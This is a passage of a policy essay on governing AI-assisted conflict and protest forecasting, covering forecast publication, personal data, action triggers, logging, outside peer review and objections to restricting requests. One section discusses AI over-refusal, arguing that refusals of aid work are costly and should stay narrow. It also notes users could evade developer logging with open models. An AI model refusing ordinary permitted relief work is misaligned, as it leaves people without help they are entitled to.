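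Users should publish their forecasts where they safely can, so that outsiders can score them and residents can move out of harm's way. Anyone can check whether a forecast was published, but a team could publish a province-level map and secretly give police a street-level one. Publication can also be dangerous, because police can read published forecasts too. A handbook from GPPAC (2018), a network of peacebuilding groups, discusses public versus restricted access to warnings. Street-level forecasts of peaceful protest should stay restricted, but an outside reviewer should be able to see them.

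Forecasting requests should contain no personal data, and neither should the assistant's answers. Software can catch careless users by scanning for usernames, phone numbers and identity numbers. But a determined user could delete the usernames and keep the text of each post, which someone may be able to trace to its author with a search engine. Replacing names with code numbers also doesn't protect anyone if the user keeps the key. Uploading counts instead of posts is safer.

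The user should state in advance what protective action a warning will lead to. In the Philippines, for example, UN aid begins when a forecast gives a more than 50% chance that a typhoon will damage 80,000 houses in a given area, according to a review by the Centre for Humanitarian Data (2022), part of the UN's humanitarian office. Teams that forecast conflict cannot copy this exactly, because the review found no good case for triggering aid on conflict models alone. The models were poor at predicting new conflicts, and the link between predicted fighting and people's needs was unclear. A team could still commit to calling a named mediation office or checking food stocks whenever a forecast passes a threshold.

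A reviewer can compare those promises with travel and spending records. This would also help with a common failing, the lack of sustained preventive action after a warning. EUISS (2024), the EU's security think tank, identifies the lack of mechanisms for such action as the weak spot of the EU's conflict early warning system. But a dishonest user could send the mediators as promised and also pass the forecast to the security service. Spending records would not reveal that, so the agreement should also require the user to list everyone who receives the forecasts.

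Logging gives the developer a record of what approved users asked for. Some business customers buy services that keep no data, and VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* reports that OpenAI may restrict its vetted cyber tools in such cases. An early-warning scheme could restrict access in the same way, though users could evade logging by doing the sensitive step on an open model. Logs also create a risk, because a court or a hacker could obtain an aid agency's questions about a tense village. The developer should delete logs after a fixed period and, where the law allows, tell the agency about any government demand for them.

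Outside review is the most demanding condition, and the UN's humanitarian office has already tried a version of it. Centre for Humanitarian Data's *A Peer Review Framework for Predictive Analytics in Humanitarian Response* (2019) sets out a process in three steps:

1. Staff check whether the model is ready for review, including what action its output will inform and whether the code and data are available.
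2. Three outside experts assess it. One examines the statistics, one the ethics and one its relevance to humanitarian work.
3. The reviewers meet to discuss their findings and send the organisation a report.

The ethical reviewer considers what a false alarm or a missed crisis would mean for each group involved, including the affected population and the host government. The reviewer also checks whether anyone could use the output to re-identify individuals or vulnerable groups, which is the right check for a street-level forecast. The Centre for Humanitarian Data updated the framework in March 2020 and published a review of the Danish Refugee Council's forecasting model that October.

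The draft lets the organisation under review decide whether anyone else sees the results, so an organisation with a bad report could keep it private. That is a serious weakness for a developer's purposes, and a developer should make access conditional on receiving the report directly. The draft also estimates that a review takes one to two months, which is too slow for a team facing an election in three weeks. A developer could give such a team provisional access to district forecasts, with finer detail after the review.

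The reviewers also need to be independent of the governments whose people they protect. Anticipation Hub, a platform for organisations that act ahead of crises, doubts that government-based systems could count as politically independent sources of conflict forecasts. It notes that governments often finance specialised research institutes too, and suggests a consortium instead. A consortium could also vouch for local groups that would fail an ordinary identity check.

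### Objections to restricting requests, and replies

A government that meets a refusal can download an open model or build its own tool, as some users in the published misuse cases did. This is a decisive objection to refusing country forecasts, which are already public. The objection is weaker when an assistant would do weeks of work, because moving to another model takes time and skilled staff. Governments seem to prevent more protest when they have more money, so the added expense should reduce repression somewhat, though no study has measured by how much. A developer can reasonably decline to make repression cheaper, but it should not claim that its refusals stop repression.

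Elected governments also have a duty to keep order, and some officials think suppliers should not obstruct them. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, objecting to any company setting policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed". He told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon would follow existing surveillance law but would not let suppliers set its rules.

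Anthropic's Dario Amodei accepts part of this. He wrote that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions, but he still would not give up the two disputed limits, according to OPB's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026). A company that declines a job leaves the government free to do the work itself. Police can also keep order at a march without a ranking of its organisers, since the proposals above would give them turnout estimates, riot forecasts and help with crowd safety.

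A deeper version of the objection is that companies have no standing to judge governments at all. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that government is "supposed to be more powerful than private companies" (Gizmodo, *Sam Altman Says Government Should Be More Powerful Than Corporations*). Scholars have raised related doubts about Anthropic's constitution. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, published by the California Law Review, notes that the constitution gives Claude a right of conscientious objection, which people normally reserve for those with genuine moral commitments, such as soldiers and doctors. An expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026) notes that the constitution never uses the term "human rights", although the 2023 version referred to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

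The best reply is to judge requests instead of governments. If a developer refuses to rank march organisers for anyone, it does not have to decide whether Norway or Iran deserves its trust. X's ban on monitoring protests likewise applies to any entity. The developer can also base its refusals on the right of peaceful assembly, which most states have accepted in a treaty, instead of on its own opinions. Altman himself has pledged that OpenAI will not conduct mass surveillance even if it becomes legal, according to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026). A company still has to judge whom to trust when it approves early-warning users or signs government contracts, and it needs outside reviewers most for those decisions.

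Restrictions can also hurt the people they are meant to protect. Nearly 100 million people in 23 conflict-affected countries lacked secure access to food in 2020, according to the Centre for Humanitarian Data, and aid agencies cannot plan help for them without discussing violence. A model that associates "unrest" with danger might refuse an ordinary question about road closures. Anthropic tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe. Developers should keep refusals narrow, so that most relief work needs no approval, and test for wrongful refusals as carefully as for harmful answers.

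Getting approval would still be harder for some users than for others. A large agency has lawyers to fill in the forms, but three volunteers running a phone line do not, even though they may know the town best. Researchers who study how states target activists may also need records about individuals. They could work under an ethics board with data from which a university has removed names, but some useful studies would be slower or would not happen.

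The opposing argument is that small contributions add up. Anthropic's constitution makes this argument by calling Claude one of "many hands". A secret police force once needed clerks to copy names into files, and some of them could refuse or leak. Extracting usernames, cleaning columns and drafting a report may each take a minute and look like office work, but if an assistant does these tasks, the force no longer needs those clerks.

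A government can replace an assistant that refuses far more quickly than it can replace a clerk or a soldier, so one developer's refusal is a weak check if its competitors accept the work. Developers would do better to refuse the same few kinds of request and tell each other about accounts they ban. They should not refuse every request that involves a spreadsheet with names in it, because nearly all of those are harmless.

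Grill would go much further and stop both research on predicting civil unrest and its use by government agencies. He rejects the EMBERS team's argument that forecasts would help governments hear grievances, because activists usually state their demands before they march and a government could talk to them. This is a good argument against forecasting the street and hour of a march to learn what people want. It is less persuasive for violence, because an armed group planning a massacre does not tell the government beforehand. Grill also accepts that forecasts might help uncover human rights abuses or draw attention to unrest that a state is suppressing. A complete ban would prevent those uses too, while still leaving the police with their lists.
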